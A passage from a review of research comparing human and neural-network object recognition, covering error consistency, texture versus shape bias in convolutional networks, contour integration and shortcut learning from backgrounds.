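The difference between scores such as 0.178 and 0.240 is hard to judge without knowing how precise they are. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) estimated that precision and gave the measure a simple interpretation. If two observers are equally accurate, their error consistency is the probability that one copies the other's result on an image rather than answering independently. In the example with two observers at 80% accuracy, the second would copy the first on 37.5% of the images. They would agree by chance on 68% of the remaining 62.5%, which adds 42.5 points and brings their total agreement to 80%.

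This interpretation is no longer exact when one observer is more accurate than the other. Unequal accuracy also limits how high the score can go. Observers who are right on 90% and 60% of the images must disagree on at least 30% of them, so they agree on at most 70%. Their expected agreement is 58%, so their error consistency cannot exceed 0.12 / 0.42, or about 0.29. If exactly one observer is always right, the score is zero however well the other does. If both are always right, the score is undefined because there are no errors to compare.

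People are usually closer in accuracy to each other than to a network, so this limit is usually higher for pairs of people. It probably affects the 2020 result for cue-conflict images, where the shape counts as the correct answer. People nearly always follow the shape, while standard networks more often follow the texture. If a person were right on 80% of such images and a network on 20%, the pair's score could not exceed 0.12. Part of the difference between 0.331 and 0.068 may therefore come from the networks' low accuracy alone.

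The limit may also contribute to the split between the five datasets and the twelve. A model's highest possible score rises as its accuracy gets closer to human accuracy, so greater accuracy raises the limit where people are ahead and lowers it where models are already ahead.

But the limit that a difference in accuracy puts on error consistency seems too weak to explain the whole gap. CLIP's accuracy typically differed from a person's by about 15 percentage points on a given dataset and level of distortion. If two observers are 80% and 65% accurate, their error consistency can be as high as 0.63, more than twice CLIP's actual score of 0.281.

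Klein and colleagues measured the score's uncertainty by bootstrapping. They drew a random sample from the recorded trials, allowing repeats, and recalculated the score. They did this many times and took the middle 95% of the results as a confidence interval. In simulations with 400 trials, this interval was about 0.2 wide, roughly as large as the difference between people and models in the 2021 study. Individual conditions in that study had only 160 to 640 images.

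Averaging over many conditions makes the final scores steadier. When Klein and colleagues resampled the whole 2021 study, people were still clearly more consistent with each other than any model was with them. The ranking of the models was much less certain, because the intervals of neighbouring models overlapped. Klein and colleagues conclude that many reported differences between models are not statistically significant.

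The ranking is still informative about models that are far apart in it. Its average correlation with the resampled rankings (Kendall's τ) was 0.88, so about 94% of model pairs kept their order on average. Models with overlapping intervals may still differ in how consistent they are with people. Because both models in a pair were tested on the same images, testing the difference between them directly could be more sensitive than comparing their separate intervals.

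Brain-Score uses the same human data in its behavioural ranking. Klein and colleagues estimated that a version of CLIP was the most consistent with people of the ranked models, but any other model in the top ten could have been second. They had to make assumptions about the spread of the scores because the benchmark does not store the models' answers to individual images. For new experiments, they recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer and about 75% accuracy, which leaves enough mistakes to compare.

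### Grading distortions by how hard people find them

Averaging over all levels of distortion mixes images that people recognise easily with images they can barely make out. The distortion settings do not help to separate them, because there is no obvious way to equate an amount of blur with an amount of noise. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) therefore puts 14 of the 17 datasets on a common scale based on human accuracy.

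They converted each person's accuracy a to ln(a / (1 − a)), which spreads out values close to 100%. The score for a distorted condition is

(average for distorted pictures − average for undistorted pictures) / standard deviation for undistorted pictures.

On this scale, accuracy on undistorted pictures averaged 2.14, with a standard deviation of 0.28. If everyone were right on half the pictures in a condition, the converted accuracy would be 0 and the condition's score would be (0 − 2.14) / 0.28, or about −7.6. At 70% accuracy, the score would be about −4.6. Conditions that look very different can get almost the same score, as can happen with particular levels of blur and loss of coarse detail.

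A statistical model sorted the conditions into four groups: little or no difficulty, mild distortion, severe distortion, and distortion so extreme that people were guessing. Xu and colleagues left the last group out of the comparison with neural networks because mistakes are not very informative when the object is no longer recognisable.

Xu and colleagues also recorded which wrong answers people gave. Misclassification agreement measures how often two observers chose the same wrong category for images they both got wrong, again corrected for chance. Under mild distortion, people tended to miss the same images and often made the same mistake, but their mistakes differed more as the distortion grew. Xu and colleagues therefore divided each model's agreement with people by the agreement between people in the same condition.

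The study compared people with 31 models from three families: convolutional networks, vision transformers, and image-text models such as CLIP. Under mild distortion, convolutional networks and image-text models resembled people more than vision transformers did. Under severe distortion, vision transformers and image-text models resembled people about equally, and both did so more than convolutional networks. No model agreed with people nearly as closely as people agreed with each other.

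Vision transformers agreed little with people under mild distortion, but poor recognition does not explain this, since they often matched or beat the other models in accuracy on undistorted pictures. Convolutional networks had almost no error consistency with people under severe blur and severe noise, where a steep drop in their accuracy also limits the score. They also rarely chose the same wrong answers as people, and unequal accuracy is a less obvious explanation for that. A network that labels nearly every noisy picture a bottle, as some did in the earlier experiments, cannot reproduce the variety of people's mistakes.

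Xu and colleagues suggest that mild distortion leaves both texture and shape partly intact. A network that uses texture and a person who uses shape could then succeed and fail on many of the same images. If so, their similar errors under mild distortion would not mean that they use the same cues, and the similarity would disappear once stronger distortion destroyed the texture.

It is less certain that architecture causes the difference between the families, because the image-text models were trained on different data from most of the others. The group of vision transformers also included an EfficientNet, a convolutional network trained on a larger dataset. Still, convolutional networks in the same subfamily, such as two versions of VGG, agreed with people in more similar ways than networks from different subfamilies did.

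### What can mistakes reveal about mechanism?

If a model predicts human responses well, some vision scientists treat it as a model of how human vision works. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022) reject this inference in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*. They note that a digital clock perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical clock but has no gears or springs. Similarly, a network could predict every human answer and still recognise objects differently from people.

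Bowers and colleagues mainly criticize benchmarks such as Brain-Score. The 2021 study by Geirhos and colleagues changed one property of the pictures at a time, which lets researchers test what a network relies on. Brain-Score averages the results over all 17 datasets, so a model that fails on line drawings but copes with noise can get the same score as one with the opposite weakness. Bowers and colleagues want researchers to judge models by controlled experiments instead, and to prefer severe tests, which a model would probably fail if it were wrong.

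Comparing CORnet-S with ResNet-50 supports part of this argument. Only CORnet-S is recurrent, yet the two make very similar mistakes, so their mistakes did not reveal this difference in construction. How much this matters depends on what one means by mechanism. Wichmann and Geirhos note that any recurrent network that runs for a fixed number of steps can be rewritten as a deeper network without recurrence that performs the same computation. Those two networks would give the same answers, so comparing their answers could not distinguish them.

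In a reply to Bowers and colleagues, Schrimpf and others object that the critics dispute the leading models of human vision without offering an alternative, and avoid public benchmarks. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) also defend the networks, arguing that they offer psychology a general framework that can cover many visual abilities at once and still address individual findings. The lack of a rival is a good reason to keep working with networks, but it does not answer the point about clocks, because the best available predictor can still work differently from the thing it predicts.

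Networks respond as people do in some controlled experiments. *Human-like dissociations between confidence and accuracy in convolutional neural networks* reports an experiment that varied the energy of a stimulus. Raising the energy increases both the signal and its variability. Convolutional networks responded in the same way as people, and the explanation that researchers had proposed for people also fitted the networks. But the paper adds that the similarity may come from the stimulus rather than from anything people and networks have in common, so even this controlled experiment leaves the mechanism uncertain.

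Researchers can also check directly which parts of a picture an observer uses. *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* (Linsley and Serre, 2023) describes an online game called ClickMe, in which people mark the parts of a picture that identify the object. The game covers about a quarter of ImageNet's images. People tended to mark animals' faces and cars' wheels and headlights. A vision transformer relied partly on the grass to recognise a hare, while people looked almost only at the hare's head.

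Across many networks, the match between the parts of an image that people and networks use has begun to fall as ImageNet accuracy rises. Linsley and Serre agree with Bowers and colleagues that the mismatch is widespread, but they attribute it to the training data and objectives rather than the architecture. When they added the ClickMe markings to the training of leading networks, the match improved significantly. The mismatch is compatible with some models making more human-like mistakes on sketches, since a network can misclassify the same pictures as a person while using different parts of them.

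It is also unclear how much of human vision a model has to reproduce. Lonnqvist, Bornet and colleagues (2021), for example, ask in *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision* whether a network ought to experience visual illusions. Until researchers agree on such questions, they cannot say which failures would refute a model. Error consistency directly tests whether a model predicts what people will find hard to recognise, but a high score would be only a first step towards explaining how people recognise images.

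Wichmann and Geirhos also distinguish prediction from explanation. They call deep networks promising but not yet adequate models of how people recognise objects at a glance, and stress that they are judging the networks of 2023. To show how much people and networks differ, they imagine two sets of pictures. One would contain adversarial images and objects seen from slightly different angles, which people would recognise easily and networks could get entirely wrong. The other would contain distorted pictures that networks recognise but people consistently fail to recognise. They argue that nobody could assemble both sets if people and networks recognised images in similar ways.

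To show that people and networks consistently differ in which images they get right, a researcher would have to choose the images using one group of people and then get the same result with a second group. Even two people disagree about many images, so a researcher could pick one set that only the first person gets right and another that only the second does.

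## Do convolutional networks recognise texture rather than shape?

When an image combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, convolutional networks trained on ImageNet usually name the texture, while people nearly always name the shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues concluded that these networks recognise objects mainly by texture, and that this helps explain why they fail on distorted images.

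Later experiments support only part of this. Standard networks do tend to follow texture when it conflicts with shape, although flaws in the test images make it hard to say how strongly. On ordinary photographs, their accuracy also depends heavily on the shapes of small parts, such as a beak or a wheel. Training a network to prefer shape does not reliably make it robust, so a preference for texture does not explain the brittleness on its own.

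### Which cue wins in a conflict?

Many researchers used to assume that networks combine edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. Geirhos and colleagues first tested this by removing cues from 160 colour pictures of objects on white backgrounds, all of which AlexNet, VGG-16, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 classified correctly. The networks also recognised greyscale versions, but did much worse than people on black silhouettes and line drawings. This was weak evidence that they ignore shape, since a network trained on photographs may fail on line drawings only because it was not trained on them.

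The researchers therefore made images that look more like photographs, using style transfer, which redraws one picture with the fine patterns of another. One picture supplied the shape, such as a cat, and another supplied the texture, such as elephant skin. The textures came from 48 pictures, three for each of the usual 16 categories. Bottles have no skin or fur, so a bottle texture was a picture of many bottles side by side. The researchers made five images for every pairing of a shape category with a texture category, 1,280 in total. In 80 of them the two categories were the same, which left 1,200 in which shape and texture conflicted.

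Ten people saw each image briefly and clicked on one of 16 icons. Their instructions said that there was no right or wrong answer. The researchers then calculated

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

Shape bias is the percentage of answers that match an image's shape, out of those that match either its shape or its texture. It was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. ResNet-50 classified a cat with elephant skin as an Indian elephant. Another ten people were told to choose the texture but still leaned towards the shape.

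The size of the difference depends on how the images are made. When the researchers filled silhouettes with a texture instead of using style transfer, the networks' preference for texture was weaker.

### Recognition from small patches

A network can do well on ImageNet without any information about an object's overall shape. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built networks called BagNets by replacing many of ResNet-50's 3 × 3 filters with 1 × 1 filters, which take in only one position at a time. Each of the final features then depends on a patch only 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, in an image 224 pixels wide. A BagNet gives every patch n a score z(n, k) for each class k, then averages the scores:

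z(k) = (1/N) Σ z(n, k), with the sum running over all N patches.

A BagNet averages the evidence from its patches, so its output doesn't depend on where they lie in the image. A picture of five loose wheels would therefore give it more evidence for a bicycle than a photograph of a real bicycle would.

According to Geirhos and colleagues, a BagNet had a top-5 accuracy of 70.0% with 9-pixel patches. Its accuracy rose to 80.5% with 17-pixel patches, about the same as AlexNet's, and to 87.6% with 33-pixel patches.

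These scores show that small patches contain enough information to classify most ImageNet images, but an ordinary network can use the whole image and might work differently. Brendel and Bethge therefore looked for similarities between ordinary networks and those limited to small patches. They scrambled photographs in a way that keeps local patterns but destroys the overall layout. People found many of the scrambled images very hard to recognise, but VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%.

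They also blanked out patches of an image, first one at a time and then all together. In a BagNet, the separate effects add up exactly to the combined effect if the patches are far enough apart. This was nearly true of VGG-16 for patches more than 30 pixels apart. In deeper and more accurate networks, distant parts of the image interacted more, so those networks were less like BagNets.

A small patch can also contain more than texture. BagNets recognised flamingos by their beaks, for example, and a beak has its own shape. The BagNet results are therefore better evidence that networks can classify images without using global shape than that they can do so without using any shape.

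### How training changes the preference

Texture bias could come from the convolutional design or from the training. To find out which, Geirhos and colleagues made Stylized-ImageNet by giving every ImageNet picture the style of a randomly chosen painting. The outlines mostly remain, but the texture no longer predicts the class. A BagNet with 9-pixel patches, trained and tested on these pictures, had a top-5 accuracy of only 10.0%.

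Training a ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet instead of ordinary ImageNet photographs raised its shape bias from 22% to 81%. The network trained on stylised images scored 79.0% on stylised images and 82.6% on ordinary photographs, whereas the one trained on ordinary photographs scored 16.4% on stylised images. The same architecture can therefore learn to favour either texture or shape.

In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) then looked for the causes of this bias in ordinary ImageNet training. They first trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 to name either the shape or the texture in images where the two conflict. The fairest comparison used large letters made of small copies of another letter, because the best possible score was the same for both tasks. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately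 as the small ones.

One cause of the bias towards texture is the random cropping of training photographs. A crop can cover as little as 8% of the photograph, so it may show a dog's fur but not its outline. When Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on the centre of each photograph instead, its shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, but its ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 70.7%.

They then varied the appearance of the training photographs. Each row of the table adds one change to those in the rows above, and all figures are percentages.

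| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-Sketch accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with random crops | 19.5 | 76.6 | 22.4 |
| + altered colours | 25.8 | 76.9 | 28.1 |
| + blur | 30.7 | 76.8 | 29.0 |
| + noise | 36.1 | 75.9 | 29.8 |
| + crops of at least 64% of the image | 48.7 | 73.5 | 30.9 |
| + more images altered | 55.2 | 72.0 | 30.4 |
| + three times as much training | 62.2 | 71.1 | 30.5 |

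The final network classifies images by shape more often than by texture, even though it was not trained on any paintings. But its shape bias poorly predicts how well it recognises drawings, which contain hardly any texture. Altering colours alone produced most of the gain on ImageNet-Sketch. The last three steps raised shape bias by another 26 points but accuracy on drawings by less than one point.

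### Flaws in the cue-conflict test

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, found three faults in the cue-conflict design. The textures also contain colours and pieces of shape, such as parts of the small clocks that make up a clock texture. Style transfer spreads the texture over the background too, so a network that combines evidence from the whole image gets far more evidence for the texture than for the shape. Finally, people answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape. People told to choose the texture used the same icons, so their answers can't rule this out.

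Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that the shape and texture in cue-conflict images are often not equally easy to recognise. A keyboard covered in elephant skin hardly looks like a keyboard, and a bear can become unrecognisable under a clock texture. When the researchers asked people to name either the shape or the texture in such images, agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures. An image is a poor test of whether people prefer texture to shape if they can't identify the texture.

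The test also restricts answers to 16 categories. Suppose a network's first three choices among all 1,000 ImageNet classes are rabbit, cat and dog. Rabbit is not one of the 16, so the test may record "cat", and the network gets credit for a shape that was not its first choice. With all classes allowed, the average convolutional network named the shape in 4% of the images and the texture in 21%, a shape bias of 16%. With restricted answers, the figures were 20% and 30%, a shape bias of 40%. The restriction therefore made the networks look less biased towards texture than they were.

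Another objection is that shape bias is a ratio: the number of shape answers divided by the number of answers that name either the shape or the texture. A network that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% has a shape bias of 80%, and so does one that recognises both ten times as often. A network's shape bias can also rise without any improvement in recognising shapes, because it has become worse at recognising textures. Hermann and colleagues found that the ordinary ResNet-50 named the shape in 11.7% of images and the texture in 48.4%, so about 40% of its answers do not count towards its shape bias.

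Even if these objections are correct, standard networks choose texture more often than shape on these images. But the objections make it unsafe to treat a score such as 22% as a general property of a network, because a fair test would need shape and texture to be equally visible.

### What happens when one cue is removed?

A network may label a cat with elephant skin as an elephant, yet still recognise an ordinary cat after its fur has been smoothed. The cue it follows when shape and texture conflict is not necessarily the one it depends on for recognition, so Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained.

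The researchers used 50 ImageNet photographs from each of the 16 categories. To disrupt global shape, they cut each photograph into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the tiles. A 6 × 6 grid also broke up local shape, such as an animal's face. To reduce texture, they used a bilateral filter, which averages neighbouring pixels of similar colour, smoothing fine detail but keeping strong edges. They also converted the photographs to greyscale to remove colour.

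Twenty people took part, and nobody saw more than one version of the same photograph. Each image appeared for 200 ms, followed by a mask. People chose from written category names instead of icons, or answered "not clear". The table shows accuracy on the altered photographs as a percentage of accuracy on the originals. The newer ResNet-50 has the same architecture as the standard one but a modern training recipe, and ConvNeXtV2 is a more recent convolutional network.

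| Observer | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95 | 65 | 93 | 97 |
| EfficientNet | 87 | 24 | 89 | 99 |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

The standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when texture was reduced, so it can't have depended on fine texture alone. It kept only 28% when local shape was broken up. Newer training raised that figure to 62%, so the weakness does not come from the architecture alone. But newer training did not help every design, since EfficientNet kept only 24%.

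The 80% and 28% figures are hard to compare, however, because the filter was gentler than the shuffling. In the researchers' measurements, a nearly identical filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left 18% of the shape. With a stronger filter, the network might have lost much more accuracy.

Shuffling also damages more than shape. The 36 tiles are about 37 pixels wide, and only about 2% of 33-pixel patches lie entirely inside one tile. Most of the patches a BagNet uses would therefore contain a false edge where two unrelated tiles meet, even though a BagNet does not use the arrangement of the tiles. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their alterations remove no cue completely and may add such artefacts. Their results are good evidence that networks do not use only texture, but weaker evidence that shape matters more than texture.

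Which cues a network relies on also depends on the task. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on medical images, removing colour usually greatly reduced accuracy. Networks trained on aerial and satellite photographs lost much more accuracy without texture than networks trained on everyday objects. A field or a residential area has no characteristic outline, so texture is a sensible cue there.

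### REFINED-BIAS

Kim and colleagues also replaced the cue-conflict test with REFINED-BIAS, in which each image shows only one cue, shape or texture. It has 6,000 images in 20 classes. Ten classes, such as clocks and hourglasses, have a distinctive shape, and ten, such as strawberries and brain coral, have a distinctive texture. In a study with 88 people, agreement on the new images was 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture, far higher than on the cue-conflict images.

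Instead of counting correct answers, the test records how high the correct label comes among all 1,000 classes:

sensitivity = (1/N) Σ 1 / r(i), with the sum running over all N images.

Here r(i) is the rank of the correct label for image i. If the correct label ranks first, second and fourth on three images, the sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25) / 3, or about 0.58. Shape and texture get separate scores, so a network that is good at both no longer looks the same as one that is bad at both. The shape preference is the shape score divided by the sum of the two scores.

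The baseline ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49 on REFINED-BIAS, almost evenly balanced, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. Among 32 ResNet-50 networks trained in different ways, those with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to be more sensitive to both shape and texture. Results from the two tests differed most for networks trained on adversarial examples. These networks seemed to have gained a strong preference for shape on the cue-conflict images, but on REFINED-BIAS their preference had not changed significantly and they had not become more sensitive to either cue.

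The new images give a clearer measure of what a network can recognise, but they no longer contain conflicting cues, so a balanced score does not show which cue a network would rely on if the two conflicted. The texture and shape images also come from different classes. Convolutional networks were right on 63% of the texture images and 46% of the shape images, but it is unclear how much of this gap comes from the cues rather than the choice of classes. The researchers also validated the test partly by checking that it gave the results they expected from each kind of training, which makes those results less independent as evidence.

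### Recognising objects from broken outlines

People can recognise a pan in a drawing even when most of its outline is missing, by joining the separate fragments into a continuous line. Vision scientists call this ability contour integration. Recognising such drawings is a stricter test of global shape than recognising images in which shape and texture conflict, because no single fragment identifies the object.

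In *Contour integration in humans and CNNs*, Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2026) compared how well 50 people and 1,038 networks, both convolutional networks and transformers, recognised objects from 12 everyday categories, such as bananas and shovels. Both groups did very well on full-colour pictures. Other images showed the objects' outlines broken into either short line segments, which point along the outline, or dots, which have no direction. On these, people scored between roughly 20% and 80%, while most networks did only slightly better than chance (1 in 12, or 8.3%).

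The fuller account is by Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025), in *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*. They showed each picture for 200 ms, starting with 12% of the fragments and ending with all of them. They also tested the networks in two ways. In one, the networks answered directly with their ImageNet classes. In the other, the researchers trained a new final layer on 120 other fragmented images, in case the network had the right information inside it but did not use it. The curves that they fitted to the results give these approximate accuracies, in per cent:

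| Share of fragments shown | People | Networks, direct answers | Networks, new final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 21 | 7 | 25 |
| 35% | 52 | 11 | 35 |
| 100% | 83 | 15 | 44 |

With very few fragments, the retrained networks did about as well as people. But doubling the number of fragments raised people's accuracy by about 20 points and the networks' by only 6, so the networks made much less use of the extra outline. OpenAI's vision-language model GPT-4o, however, came close to human accuracy without any extra training.

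People did better with line segments than with dots, and so did many of the networks. The researchers call this difference in accuracy integration bias, and it was larger in networks trained on more images. Training set size also correlated strongly with accuracy on the fragments (0.81). Part of this correlation is unsurprising, since the smallest training sets had only a few hundred images, and networks trained on so few perform poorly on any kind of image.

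Lonnqvist and colleagues argue that contour integration underlies human-like recognition and that networks can learn it from enough data. But Herzog and colleagues stress that networks recognise full-colour objects well without it, and ask whether recognising contours and recognising objects might be separate processes in people too. Herzog and colleagues' reading fits the results for ordinary pictures better. A network can name photographs very accurately yet be almost unable to recognise a broken outline, so high accuracy on photographs does not require a human-like use of global shape.

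### Does shape bias protect against distortion?

Noise and blur change an object's surface more than its outline, so a network that relies on shape ought to be more robust. Geirhos and colleagues found some support for this. Their ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet beat an ordinary one on almost every distortion they tested except blur. A network trained on both stylised and ordinary photographs had a mean corruption error of 69.3 on ImageNet-C, compared with 76.7 for ordinary training.

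But a strong preference for shape did not reduce errors overall. The network trained only on stylised images, which had a shape bias of 81%, scored 77.3, slightly worse than the ordinary network. It made fewer errors than the ordinary network on noisy images but more on blurred, brightened and JPEG-compressed ones. It did lose less accuracy when images were distorted, because it started from a much lower accuracy on clean photographs (60.2% against 76.1%).

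Besides changing shape bias, stylised training shows the network the same kinds of object in a huge variety of colours and patterns. In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) separated these two effects. They trained versions of ResNet-18 on 20 ImageNet classes, using photographs, edge maps (white outlines on black) and stylised versions of both. All the networks also trained on ordinary photographs and classified about 87% of clean ones correctly. The middle columns count answers to 100 cue-conflict images, and the last column gives average accuracy on the 15 distortions of ImageNet-C.

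| Extra training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias (%) | Accuracy on distorted images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 22 | 64.7 |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 94 | 77.6 |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75 | 62.0 |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90 | 71.8 |
| Edge maps and stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 93 | 71.6 |
| Stylised edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63 | 79.0 |

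Adding edge maps to the training images quadrupled the number of shape answers but left the network slightly less accurate on distorted images than one with no extra training images. Whether edge maps or stylised photographs produce more shape bias depends on whether one counts shape answers or takes the ratio. Of the five networks with extra training images, the one trained on the blended images had the weakest preference for shape by either measure, yet it was the most accurate on distorted images. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that varied styles make networks robust and that shape bias is mostly a by-product.

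They also found that an ordinary network already contains useful features that it barely uses. They froze all its filters and retrained only the numbers that rescale and shift the filters' outputs. Retraining these on blurred images raised accuracy on blur from 43% to 77%, and retraining them on stylised photographs doubled the network's shape answers. This suggests that brittleness comes partly from how a network weights its features, not only from which features it has. It doesn't solve brittleness, because the network was retrained on the same distortion it was tested on.

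In a larger comparison, *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) also found that shape bias alone predicts little about a network's accuracy. They tested 48 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in how they were trained, all using only ImageNet data. Networks with more shape bias were less accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs. On the other tests, networks trained on adversarial examples often followed a different trend from the rest, so no single relationship held for all 48. The best network on ImageNet-A, the set of photographs that fool a ResNet-50, had a shape bias of only 17%.

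Researchers still design training methods on the assumption that texture bias causes brittleness. In *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs*, for example, Ranabhat, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried two methods meant to encourage networks to use shape. The methods raised accuracy on distorted CIFAR-10 pictures by 0.3 and 0.8 percentage points. The researchers did not measure whether the networks' shape bias had changed, so these small gains can't be credited to shape.

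Comparisons across architectures look more favourable to shape. Lonnqvist and colleagues found a correlation of 0.67 between integration bias and accuracy on ImageNet-C among 50 networks. But networks trained on more images tended to have a larger integration bias, and the extra images could also have improved their robustness in other ways. *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition* (Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues, 2025) ranked 43 classifiers, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and image-text models, by cue-conflict shape bias and by accuracy on distorted images. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.79.

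They got a better prediction by measuring how well a network copes with losing either cue. One version of each picture had its texture smoothed away, and another had its shape broken up by filling irregular cells with random pieces of the picture. The score is

(accuracy without texture + accuracy without shape) / (2 × accuracy on the originals).

ResNet-101 was right on 32.6% of the pictures without texture, 84.8% of those without shape and 98.9% of the originals, which gives a score of 0.59. Networks' rankings by this score and by accuracy on distorted images had a correlation of 0.95, partly because smoothing and shuffling are also distortions, and a network that copes with two of them will probably cope with others. But individual networks also show why being able to use both cues matters more than the balance between them. A large ConvNeXt had a shape bias of 35% and averaged 78% on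 the distorted images, while a version of CLIP had a shape bias of 56% and averaged 70%. The ConvNeXt was more accurate than the CLIP network both without texture and without shape.

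## Can a network score well by using cues that hold only in its dataset?

Yes. If cows stand on grass in most of the training and test photographs, a network can label many cows correctly by detecting grass. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) propose that networks score highly because they use such shortcuts, and fail suddenly because the shortcuts stop working in other conditions.

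Experiments show that networks use backgrounds, fine detail and patterns that people can't see. But these shortcuts explain failures on new backgrounds and blurred images better than failures on noisy ones, and researchers often identify a shortcut only after a network has failed.

### How an i.i.d. test can favour the wrong cue

Geirhos and colleagues trained a small fully connected network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement (an i.i.d. test), but it did no better than guessing when the shapes could appear anywhere, because it had learned a rule based on location. A rule based on shape or on the number of white pixels would also have passed the i.i.d. test, since the moons were smaller than the stars, so more test images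 of the same kind could not have shown which rule the network was using.

A shortcut can score higher than the intended rule. Suppose the task is to tell cows from seals, with equal numbers of each. In 95% of the photographs, cows are on grass and seals are on a beach. In the other 5%, the backgrounds are swapped. One classifier uses only the background, and another uses only the animal, which it identifies correctly 90% of the time. The table shows their accuracy in per cent.

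| Test photographs | Background only | Animal only |
|---|---|---|
| I.i.d. (background fits the animal in 95%) | 95 | 90 |
| Random backgrounds | 50 | 90 |
| Reversed backgrounds | 5 | 90 |

A developer who compares only i.i.d. scores would choose the classifier that ignores the animals.

Using both cues would not raise the score. If the two classifiers make unrelated mistakes, they disagree on 14% of the i.i.d. photographs. This 14% consists of 9.5% where the background classifier is right and 4.5% where the animal classifier is right, so the best rule is to follow the background whenever they disagree. That rule scores 95%, the same as using the background alone. A perfect learner trained only to maximize its i.i.d. score would therefore gain nothing by using the animal.

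If the classifier can identify the animal 97% of the time, the best rule relies on the animal instead, and a network that still relies on the background must do so for some other reason. ImageNet is probably closer to this case, since trained people label over 90% of its photographs correctly and most of the objects are easy to see.

### Animals in unfamiliar places

Camera traps, which photograph passing animals automatically, allow a real version of this test because each camera always points at the same scene. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) used 57,868 photographs from 20 places in the American Southwest. They trained Inception-v3 on photographs from ten of these places, then tested it on photographs taken at the same places on other days and at nine new places. The table gives the percentage of animals it misclassified.

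| Input | Familiar places | New places |
|---|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 19.1 | 41.0 |
| Photograph cropped to the animal | 8.1 | 19.6 |

The network made more than twice as many errors at new places as at familiar ones. The mix of species was similar at both, so it probably doesn't explain the difference.

Cropping away most of the background cut the gap from 22 to 11 percentage points. But cropping also makes the task easier everywhere, and the error rate on cropped images still more than doubled at new places. A new place can differ in lighting, camera type and viewing angle as well as in background. The experiment is good evidence that networks depend on the conditions at familiar places, but it doesn't show how much of that is due to the background.

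### Backgrounds in ImageNet

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasted them onto other backgrounds to isolate the background's effect. They grouped some of the ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, such as dog, bird, insect and vehicle. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of two ResNet-50 networks, one trained only on photographs of the nine broad classes and the other on all of ImageNet.

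| Test images | Trained on nine classes | Trained on all of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.3 | 96.2 |
| Object on a background from its own class | 89.9 | 82.3 |
| Object on a background from a random class | 75.6 | 76.3 |
| Background without the object | 43.6 | 17.8 |

Cutting and pasting leaves rough edges, which lower accuracy even when the new background suits the object. The fairest measure of background reliance is therefore the gap between the second and third rows, since both use pasted images. The gap is 14.3 points for the first network and 6.0 for the second. Xiao and colleagues could not explain why training on all of ImageNet reduced it. Using finer classes helped only slightly, and adding more images of the same classes had almost no effect.

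The first network scored 43.6% on backgrounds alone, far above the 11% expected from guessing, but part of that score may come from the objects. Xiao and colleagues covered each object with a patch of background, and the size of the patch can reveal the object's size. A network trained only on objects on black backgrounds still scored about 23% on these images.

Better networks could extract more information from backgrounds, but they depended on them less and were less often misled by them. Among five networks trained on ImageNet, the least accurate scored 15.7% on backgrounds alone and lost 13.6 points of accuracy when the pasted backgrounds became random. The most accurate scored 20.6% and lost 7.8 points.

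In a worst-case test, Xiao and colleagues searched for the backgrounds that most misled a network. For 87.5% of the objects, they found at least one background that made the network predict the background's class instead of the object's.

Training a network on objects with random backgrounds raised its accuracy on such images by 17.3 points but lowered its accuracy on the original photographs. The invented example has the same trade-off, because a classifier that ignores the background loses a cue that helps on ordinary images.

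### Fine and coarse detail

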